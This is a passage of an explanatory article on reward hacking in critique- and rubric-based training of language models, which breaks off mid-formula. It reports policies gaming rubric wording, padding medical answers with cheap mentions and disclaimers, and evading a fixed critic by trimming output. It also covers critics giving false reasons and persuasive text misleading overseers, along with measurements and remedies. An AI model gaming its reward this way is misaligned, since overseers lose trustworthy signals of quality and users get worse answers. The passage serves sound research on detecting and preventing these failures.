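# Failure modes of critique-based training: gamed, mistaken and persuasive critiques

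## What a critique is and how it becomes a training signal

Critique-based training is a family of methods that use written comments on a language model's answers to improve the model. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model (the policy) then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In ordinary RLHF, the policy receives only a number for each answer, or the fact that one answer beat another. A critique is a written statement of what is wrong or right with a particular answer, and the critic is the model or person that writes it.

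Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give a very small example. A user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes:

```
def numbers_up_to_n(n):
    return list(range(1, n + 1))
```

This answer might get a score of 0, and its critique is "Don't include n." The score shows only that something is wrong, while the critique shows what is wrong and roughly where. Python's `range` stops one short of its upper limit, so deleting the `+ 1` leaves n out. On the usual reading of "from 1 to n", though, the function is already correct. Unless the user wanted n left out, as the paper assumes, this is a false-positive critique, meaning it reports a fault that the answer does not have. A mistaken 0 would also do harm, but a mistaken critique can direct the policy to change a specific line that was correct.

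Precision and recall measure how reliable a critic is. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the critic reports. If a program has four bugs and a critique lists five, three of them genuine, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. A critic can usually raise its recall by reporting more faults, but this lowers its precision.

The judge is the model that turns an answer into a verdict, with or without seeing a critique. The overseer is the person responsible for deciding whether the answer is good, with or without help from AI. The score used in training is a proxy reward, because it stands in for the quality that people really want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while real quality stays the same or falls. In an early example from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a policy trained for too long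 against a model's judgements of harmlessness became overly harsh, or padded most of its replies to provocative prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Many of the experiments in this field train the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, each answer gets a score, and training makes the answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The size of the push on answer *i*, called its advantage, is

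*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where *r*ᵢ is its score; some versions leave out the division. Scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and every word of an answer gets the same push, including the words that had nothing to do with the mistake. (The "critic model" that GRPO famously does without is a network that predicts future reward. It writes no critiques and has nothing to do with critics in the sense used here.)

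### Why developers want critiques

Song, Chen and colleagues point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) that a pass-or-fail reward carries a single bit of information per answer. A demonstration of the right answer carries far more, but somebody has to produce it. Critiques carry more information than a pass-or-fail reward and less than a demonstration, and users and automated tools already produce many of them. The extra information matters most on hard problems, where every answer in a GRPO group scores 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing. When Hübotter and colleagues let an 8-billion-parameter model learn from the text of runtime errors and failed tests, it reached 48.8% accuracy on a set of competitive programming problems, against 41.2% with GRPO. Error messages from a running program are more trustworthy than a model's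 opinion of an essay, so this result shows how much text feedback can help when it is accurate.

Critiques also extend training to tasks with no answer key. Mathematics problems have known answers and programs have tests, but a reply to a worried patient has neither. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, filled the gap with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted written criteria, fixed before the judge sees the answer; a critique, by contrast, concerns one answer that already exists. In one experiment they trained policies on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested them on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians:

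- With a judge that simply gave marks out of ten, the policy scored 23.9%.
- Showing that judge a reference answer raised the result to 31.7%.
- A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer gave 32.0%.
- A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer gave 35.9%.

The criteria alone added about eight points, as did the reference answer alone, and the two together added about twelve. HealthBench scores by rubric, which may inflate the score of a policy trained on rubrics. But the approach also brought a relative gain on GPQA-Diamond of up to 7% over plain marks, and that multiple-choice science test is scored without rubrics.

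Written criteria are useful even when an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in a mathematical solution, which checking only the final answer would miss. Developers of large production models also use rubrics. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on its model series, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models on hard-to-verify tasks with rubrics and a judge that reasons in text.

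### Four routes from text to training

Text can reach the policy by revision, by scoring, by assisted labelling or by distillation.

| Route | Who writes the text | Who reads it | What training optimises | Where an error can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | The policy itself, or a separate critic | The policy, as it rewrites its answer | The probability of the revised answer | A mistaken critique spoils the revision, which then serves as a model answer |
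| Scoring | The judge, or the author of a rubric | The judge, before it gives a score | The judge's score | A bad criterion, a criterion badly applied, or a score that does not follow from the critique |
| Assisted labelling | A critic model | A person who rates answers | The score of a reward model that imitates the person's ratings | The person believes a false critique, or stops looking for faults it omits |
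| Distillation | A critic, a user or a software tool | The policy, during training only | Agreement between the policy without the critique and the policy with it | The policy follows a wrong critique and makes the change permanent |

The historical example of revision is the first stage of Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues designed to make an assistant less harmful without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then used a standard instruction to have the model identify ways in which its reply was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it wrote that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. They next had it rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the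 new reply advised against the idea. They repeated this cycle up to four times per prompt, drawing one of 16 written principles at random each time. They used 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model.

The researchers left the critiques out of the training data. They paired each original prompt with its revised replies, mixed in ordinary helpful answers, and trained a fresh model to imitate the replies and answers. Leaving the critiques out may have been for the best, because the researchers read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model and found that the critiques "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse, but large ones did about as well as they had with critiques.

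A plausible explanation is that the request to rewrite already contained most of what the model needed, which was the instruction to remove anything harmful. In coding, the request to revise gives no such guidance. In the number function example, the model can learn what to change only from the critique "Don't include n", so if that critique is wrong, the revision will be wrong too.

Anthropic, the AI company where Bai and colleagues did this work, has since changed the method substantially. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for its model Claude and explained that Claude itself uses the document to write training conversations and responses, and to rank possible responses.

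In the second stage of Constitutional AI, a model read two answers and a principle and picked the less harmful answer. Those picks trained a preference model, which supplied the reward. Many current systems use a generative reward model, a judge that writes a critique before giving its score or preference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train one, which is to reward it whenever its final preference matches the human label. That reward does not depend on the quality of the critique. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training such judges with human critiques, notes that this practice may reinforce unreliable critiques that happen to end in the correct judgement.

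A rubric gives the judge less freedom. Gunjal and colleagues' explicit version asks the judge about each criterion separately and computes

*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ),

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion satisfied and 0 if not. An ordinary answer key is the special case with one criterion. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a rubric for the number function contains one of each: it returns the right numbers, it copes with n below 1, it comes with a short explanation. A function that meets only the last two earns (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5, which is a fair amount of credit for returning the wrong numbers. In an alternative version the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark. That worked better in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, though nobody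 can then see how the judge weighed one criterion against another.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution as a general specification of what counts as good, fixed before any prompt arrives, and a rubric as that specification adapted to a particular prompt. A mistake in a constitution therefore affects every task, whereas a mistake in one prompt's rubric affects only that prompt unless the model that writes the rubrics keeps making it.

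Training normally discards whatever the judge writes before giving its score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) criticizes generative reward models for this, mainly because the discarded text holds more information than the number. It is also a safety problem, because a score of 0.8 pushes the policy equally hard whether the judge's reasons were sound or nonsense. A further complication in DeepSeek-V4 is that the policy's own network acts as the judge, and training improves generating and judging together. The DeepSeek-V4 report credits this arrangement with highly robust scoring. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) are warier of the general pattern in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of training with language feedback, because a model that both generates and judges may amplify its own systematic biases.

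In **assisted labelling**, a critic points out possible faults in an answer, and a person accepts or rejects them and gives the final rating. The ratings then train a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF. The critic is meant to catch faults that people miss. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built such a critic for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, and warned that its invented bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Errors the person misses are hard to trace later because they enter the data as human judgements.

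**Distillation.** During training, the policy receives a critique of its own answer and learns to behave without the critique as it would with it. Song and colleagues train it to produce the revised answer directly from the original prompt. Hübotter and colleagues have the model reassess each word of its first answer using the critique, then make the words it now rates as unlikely (ideally the `+ 1`) less probable in future. The critique's text affects training more here than on the other routes, and so do any mistakes in it. Tayal and colleagues note that models trained to use critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately.

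### Sorting the failures by who errs

The number function is enough to show four different ways in which all this can go wrong.

The policy can game a written criterion. If a rubric rewards answers that explain how they treat the upper limit, the policy can add a confident comment about the limit without changing the code. The score rises but the function is no better. This can happen even when the criterion is sensible and the judge applies it as written.

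Critics are often trained models too, with proxy rewards that they can game. A critic rewarded for every fault that a judge accepts has an incentive to write "Don't include n" about any function that uses `range`, whether or not n belongs there. A critic rewarded only for a correct verdict can give a false reason for that verdict and still earn the full reward.

An honest critic, meaning one whose reward does not favour the error, can still be mistaken. It may misread the request or be wrong about how `range` works, and people make such mistakes too. A policy trained on the resulting revision learns the error as thoroughly as if someone had planted it.

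Finally, persuasive writing can mislead the overseer. A fluent paragraph on Python range conventions may persuade a tired reviewer to mark a correct function as wrong, or a wrong one as correct. The critic may write this paragraph, or the policy may attach it to its own answer as an explanation. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method for training on critiques and lists two of the method's risks as more persuasive output and training that reinforces bias in judges and critiques.

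These failures can look identical. A developer who finds "Don't include n" attached to a correct function cannot tell from the words whether the critic was gaming the reward or had misread the request. The first problem calls for a different reward, while the second calls for a better critic or for somebody to check its claims before the policy trains on them.

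## Policies that satisfy the words of a criterion and miss its purpose

Training rewards whatever fits the wording of a criterion, even if it misses what the criterion's author wanted. Suppose a rubric for a mathematics question gives credit for defining convergence. Its author wanted a correct definition, but a judge that reads the criterion literally will give full marks to a wrong one. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to illustrate underspecified criteria. In its example of an omitted criterion, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia loses no marks.

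Shan and Shao call it linguistic reward hacking when a policy exploits gaps between a criterion's wording and its purpose. They attribute it to the ambiguity and underspecification of ordinary language. For example, what counts as "helpful" depends on who is asking and why. They present this as their own synthesis of the literature, so measurements have to come from other work.

Most of the good measurements concern rubrics. A rubric stays the same each time the policy meets a prompt, whereas a critic responds to each answer and can flag errors that a rubric doesn't cover, such as placing Paris in Asia. Findings about what rubrics leave out therefore apply only weakly to critiques. Findings about judges that misread answers should apply better, since a judge that mistakes a mention for an explanation can make the same mistake when writing a critique. A critic that never changes also has regular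 tendencies, which a policy can learn much as it learns a rubric.

### Half marks for a wrong diagnosis

The rubric reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. Some rubrics also list things an answer should avoid, and give them negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of the formula that covers both:

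*R* = (Σ⁺ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ + Σ⁻ |*w*ₖ|(1 − *g*ₖ)) / Σ |*w*ₖ|

Here *g*ₖ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion *k* holds and 0 if not. Σ⁺ runs over the criteria with positive weights, Σ⁻ over those with negative weights, and Σ over all of them.

A rubric for a patient's question might give the correct diagnosis a weight of 5 and five minor mentions, such as rest, fluids and when to see a doctor, a weight of 1 each. An answer that gives only the correct diagnosis scores 5/10, and so does an answer with the wrong diagnosis and all five minor mentions. Training therefore treats the two answers as equally good.

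If a lenient judge accepts the wrong diagnosis because it names a related illness, the wrong answer's score rises to 1.0. If GRPO had sampled only these two answers, the mean would be 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.25, giving the wrong answer an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1. Training would then make the correct diagnosis less likely. A stricter judge would lower the wrong answer's score only to 0.5, and the two answers would still tie because of how the criteria are weighted and summed.

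### How much of the credit is false

To measure both problems, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They trained on each domain twice, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers as a reference, but its grades were not used in training.

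They chose the two judges by having several candidates grade the untrained policy's answers and comparing each verdict with the panel's majority. "False credit" here is the share of all verdicts in which the candidate passed a criterion and the panel did not.

| Judge | Agreement, medical | False credit, medical | Agreement, science | False credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
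| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-4o-mini is old but cheap, which matters because a training run needs a verdict on every criterion of every sampled answer. Mahmoud and colleagues note that weak judges remain common partly because of cost.

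Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and asked how many of those credits the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ *w* · *N* · *J* / Σ *w* · *N*

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. *w* is the criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and *J* is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 20, and the panel unanimously rejects 13 of that 20, the rate is 65%. A credit that any panel member accepts does not count as exploitation, so the measure tends to understate exploitation.

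Under the weak judge, the share of newly rewarded behaviour that no panel member would have rewarded rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, showed almost the same rise as the small one, although they earned more reward from the panel.

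An exploitation rate is a share of new credit, so it can rise because false credit grows or because real improvements become rarer. Both seem to have happened here. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 around the middle of training and then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench's clinical conversations, the policy's score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

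To find out how the judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false credits and a smaller model sort the explanations. Three kinds of mistake came up about equally often:

- **Part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires two things and the answer supplies one, or it requires three explained examples and the answer merely lists a few. The grading instructions told every judge to refuse credit in such cases.
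- **Something the answer never states (34.6%).** The judge infers the missing claim from context, or accepts a recommendation without the reason that the criterion required.
- **A loose match (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related concept, or checks only that the answer is on the right topic. The lenient judge in the diagnosis example makes this mistake.

The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that these kinds of mistakes are common to rubric checking in general. They may be right, but a single pair of related models explained and sorted all the mistakes, and biases in those models could have made the proportions look more alike than they were.

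Some of the strong judge's remaining false credit may not have been false. On labels from medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights passes and fails equally. The strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, in the same range, so the panel is not clearly right when the two disagree. The evidence that the weak judge gave false credit is clearer, because it scored only 76.3 and 74.5 and HealthBench also showed the decline.

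### A warning sign without a panel

Three frontier models are expensive to run on every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubric. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each test prompt. Then they calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

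Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

Δ is normally negative, because the policy is more likely to write the answers when it can see the rubric. If training teaches the policy to write such answers without seeing the rubric, Δ rises towards zero. In all four runs, Δ closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. The weak judge's reward was no use for deciding when to stop training, because it peaked at or next to the final checkpoint.

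When shown the medical rubric, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel. Without the rubric, the policy never scored above 0.38 during the weak-judge run. The comparison is unfair because about half the weight in these rubrics goes to criteria that state a particular fact, so seeing the rubric gives some answers away. Still, the result suggests that the policy's difficulty was often in identifying what to include, which a critique could state directly. The gap compares the policy with a version of itself that follows the rubric, so it cannot reveal whether the rubric itself was a poor guide.

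### Correct verdicts and worse answers

The strong judge mostly applied the rubric as the panel would have. To see whether training with this judge had improved the medical policy, Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with the untrained policy on 500 prompts. Panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged without the rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

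The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria into presence criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, and absence criteria, which it meets by avoiding something, such as a false statement. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. Rubrics naturally turn out this way because a doctor or a model can list the facts a good answer should include, but can't list every way an answer can be misleading, bloated or slightly wrong.

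During training, the policy's success on presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on absence criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Success on safety disclaimers rose the most of any category, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. For a given prompt, meeting more presence criteria was correlated with more errors, but only very weakly with a higher rate of errors per claim. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these findings are all correlational, and they did not test the effect of changing the balance of criteria.

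A judge without a rubric isn't neutral either, because its verdicts depend on its instructions. The instructions for this comparison were to score conciseness and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) reused these instructions in *Eat Your Precision*, where one of their trained policies beat the untrained model on 20.7% of medical prompts under them and on 88.6% under another set.

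Other judges support the result in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training for clinical advice, gave two models pairs of answers to compare without a rubric. In medicine, both chose the untrained policy's answer more often, one in 65.7% of pairs and the other in 93.6%. In writing tasks, both chose the trained policy's answer almost every time. In science, one judge chose the untrained policy's answer in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. So rubric training does not always make answers worse, but the evidence that it did is strong for medicine and unsettled for science.

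### Why a policy goes for the cheap criteria first

Mahmoud and colleagues put the decline down to what rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts much of the blame on addition. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the policy satisfies criterion *i*, the expected reward is

Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

so raising any *p*ᵢ earns a fixed rate, *w*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, however hard the criterion is. When weights are equal, a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care earns as much as a reminder to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy may not have, and the reminder takes almost nothing.

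Giving the most important criterion a large weight helps less than one might expect. In the diagnosis example, suppose the policy gets the diagnosis right 40% of the time and makes each minor mention half the time. Getting the diagnosis right 50% of the time would add 0.05 to the expected reward and might require medical ability, while making all five mentions every time would add 0.25 and require only a habit. A policy that maximises expected reward will pick up the habit first. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof about what training will do.

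The argument makes predictions that need no training to check. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them, and recorded the change in reward:

- Naming a concrete item from the rubric, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points.
- Recommending a needless, high-risk test changed it by +0.3.
- Deleting the most important piece of advice cost 0.9.

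A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by about one point, so the last two changes are no larger than noise. An answer could drop its central recommendation, add one medical term, and receive a much higher reward.

Consistent with these numbers, training raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered what the researchers call its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria, written by physicians, to test whether an answer gets the important decision right for the patient. Given the message "My baby has a fever," the policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that a referral to a doctor not be buried in verbose text.

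Halving the limit on response length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. Giving important criteria more weight left it at 25.3. Among the changes that kept every criterion word for word, the one that helped was having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark, instead of adding up marks for each criterion. This raised appropriateness to 36.7, recovering 10.7 of the 28.1 lost points, and fits Gunjal and colleagues' earlier finding that a single mark trained better policies than a sum. Adding up marks therefore accounts for a substantial part of the loss in medicine, but most of the loss remains, and omitted criteria could well explain some of it.

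### Rewriting until the critic is satisfied

The same failure can appear with critiques, even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model edit essays while another gave it written feedback and scores. Over repeated rounds the judge's scores rose, but human ratings did not rise with them. The writing model's weights never changed, so the scores rose only because it revised the essays using the feedback in its prompt. The concern is greater when the same model writes and judges, because the judge then misses the same flaws as the writer.

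This result complicates training on revisions, because developers may well use a judge's score to decide which revisions to keep. If the score stopped reflecting quality during the revisions, the policy learns whatever the extra rounds of editing added.

*RLAC* (2025), a method for training a policy and a critic against each other, provides a test that includes training. The critic reads an answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false fact in a biography or an input that will break a program. An external validator then checks the claim. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Because the critic responds to one answer and must make a checkable claim about it, its output is much closer to a critique than a rubric is.

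The researchers also tested the method with the critic held fixed while the policy learned. In programming, the share of the critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. The policy's success on the HumanEval programming problems rose only from 91.5% to 92.1%, too small a gain to explain the drop. The critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones, and the policy had learned to avoid them by simplifying or cutting its output without fixing the bugs.

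The biographies are harder to judge. A policy trained against the unchanging critic wrote 17.8 correct facts and 3.8 false ones per biography, compared with 19.6 and 12.1 for the untrained policy. *RLAC* treats this as inflated precision, because the trained policy made fewer claims. But losing about two correct facts to remove about eight false ones looks like a fair trade for many purposes. Whether it counts as gaming depends on whether the reader wanted a full biography or a reliable one, and the critic's reward did not specify which.

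### What the remedies achieve

Using a stronger judge is the most direct remedy for false credit, and probably the first thing to try. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, replacing the weak judge with a stronger one greatly reduced exploitation and stopped it from growing. The loss of overall quality, as measured by judges without a rubric, fell from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But a stronger judge can still only check the criteria it is given, and the science policy trained with it won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

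**Rubric dropout** keeps the weak judge but varies the criteria it applies. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at every training step. They scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison within a GRPO group stayed fair. If a policy opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized", it earns nothing for the summary when that criterion is missing.

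GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, measured quality. Averaged over the last third of training, dropping half the criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's score from 28.2 to 30.1 on a hard version of HealthBench and from 50.4 to 57.4 on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions. The largest gain in medicine was 3 points, with a smaller model. Dropping 60% of the criteria eliminated the benefit, presumably because too few were left to cover the task.

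With dropout, the policies still got worse, but more slowly. On ResearchQA, the ordinary policy lost 21.5 points after its peak, and the one with 50% dropout lost 16.4. Their peaks were close together, so a developer who could recognise the peak and stop there would get most of the benefit without dropout. On average, dropout multiplies every criterion's contribution by the same factor, which GRPO then divides out, so a wrong diagnosis with five minor mentions still scores as well as a correct one. Dropout only adds noise that makes it harder for the policy to rely on any single trick.

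Duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If a rubric expresses one requirement in three ways and training drops each with probability 0.5, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped them as a block, which improved results in both domains and at every model size. They also tested giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers. This method averaged 27.0, below the 28.2 of the policy with no remedy, possibly because the criteria on which answers differ most are often the ones the policy is starting to game.

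**Protocol-level rubrics** attack the adding-up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision, and gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it holds. Within group *k*, the value of improving criterion *i* becomes

(weight of group *k* / total weight) × (the product of *p*ⱼ over the other criteria in the group),

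if the criteria succeed or fail independently. An easy mention in a group that the policy usually fails is now worth almost nothing. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as "delays urgent care" that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

Rewriting and grouping the criteria raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 for the 4-billion-parameter policy and from 29.5 to 45.8 for one twice the size, with no loss on the ordinary criteria. Most of the smaller policy's improvement came from grouping, since grouping the original criteria without rewriting them gave 34.9. But the smaller policy still scored far below the untrained model's 54.1, and its answers were still more than three times as long. The group scores are still added together, so an answer can make up for failing one stage by doing well on another.

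The choice of groups also matters, because some groupings penalize a brief correct answer more than the original rubric did. If the correct diagnosis shares a group with two of the minor mentions, and the other three mentions form a second group, the correct diagnosis alone scores 0, while a wrong diagnosis with all five mentions scores 0.3.

A simpler method did better on the target task. The researchers trained the same small model to imitate example answers released with the rubrics, without reinforcement learning. The model reached 66.3 on appropriateness and matched the protocol-level policy on HealthBench, but it lost about five points on each of two multiple-choice tests in medicine and science.

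**A precision objective** makes unnecessary material costly. Ryu and colleagues point out that a rubric reward measures only recall, in the sense of how much of the desired content an answer includes. Their method, FORK, adds a measure of precision, which is the share of the answer's sentences that are both factually correct and necessary. To decide what is necessary, each criterion has one unit of credit to divide among the sentences that address it, so five sentences making the same point get a fifth of a unit each. The grader sets a threshold, and sentences below it count as unnecessary. The reward is

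(1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

A β above 1 gives recall more influence, and a β below 1 gives precision more. With β = 1, the formula is the ordinary harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. Ryu and colleagues compared it with several other remedies on medical prompts, using GPT-5.4 to grade the results:

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to the untrained model | Characters per answer |
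|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added, for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
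| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The rows for the remedies that failed may be the most useful. A sensible first remedy is to add two criteria, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. This made almost no difference, because the other criteria on a long list easily outweigh two more. FORK applies the same two requirements to every sentence and makes the whole reward depend on them.

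FORK's lead over the judge's overall preference is small, and the comparison in that column uses the instructions that favour short, accurate answers. Ryu and colleagues also checked a second set of instructions, under which FORK won 84.8% of comparisons, but they left the ordinary rubric reward out of that check. FORK also only slightly discourages trading a correct diagnosis for minor mentions. A one-sentence correct diagnosis has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for a reward of 0.67. A wrong diagnosis followed by five correct and necessary mentions, one to a sentence, has a precision of 5/6 and the same recall, for a reward of 0.63.

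**Adversarial repair** tests a rubric for gaps before training begins. In *Rubric Armor*, one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and a separate judge has to confirm the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria remain. The cycle runs up to seven times. For the question about France, this would add a check on where Paris is.

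Accuracy at picking the better of two answers across nine test sets was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, 70.1% with the originals and 74.0% with the best competing method. The rubrics hardly grew, and on one benchmark the average went from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria. When the attacking model only described possible defects, without having to write an answer that showed them, accuracy was 71.7%, and repairs based on these unchecked claims made the rubrics less accurate than the originals on two of the nine test sets.

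Policies trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0, the smallest policy's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with repaired rubrics and to 18.2% with unrepaired ones. The most capable of the three policies started at 40.0% and reached 42.4% with repaired rubrics and 41.7% with unrepaired ones, so repair added less than a percentage point. The researchers describe their evidence about reward hacking as indirect, which seems fair, because they did not track false credit through training as Mahmoud and colleagues did. Repaired rubrics also stay fixed once training starts, so a policy may find a gap that the attacking model missed.

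Critics that adapt can keep up with the policy. When *RLAC* trained its critic alongside the policy, the share of test cases that exposed real errors stayed above 39%, and the policy reached 93.3% on HumanEval, compared with 92.1% when trained against the fixed critic. In the biographies, the policy wrote more correct facts (21.6) and fewer false ones (4.8) than the untrained model. Training a larger policy on eight-sentence biographies took about 77,000 checks, compared with 439,000 for a method that verifies every fact.

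The adaptive critic depends heavily on the validator that checks its accusations. For programs, the validator runs a test, and for biographies it consults Wikipedia. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. Medical advice and essays usually have no such validator, and another model decides whether the critic's accusation is true.

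## Which errors in a judge a policy learns to exploit first

The false credit that Mahmoud and colleagues measured comes from errors in the judge, and a policy in training exploits some of a judge's errors and never touches others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* into three parts:

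*J*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + *B*(*y*) + ε

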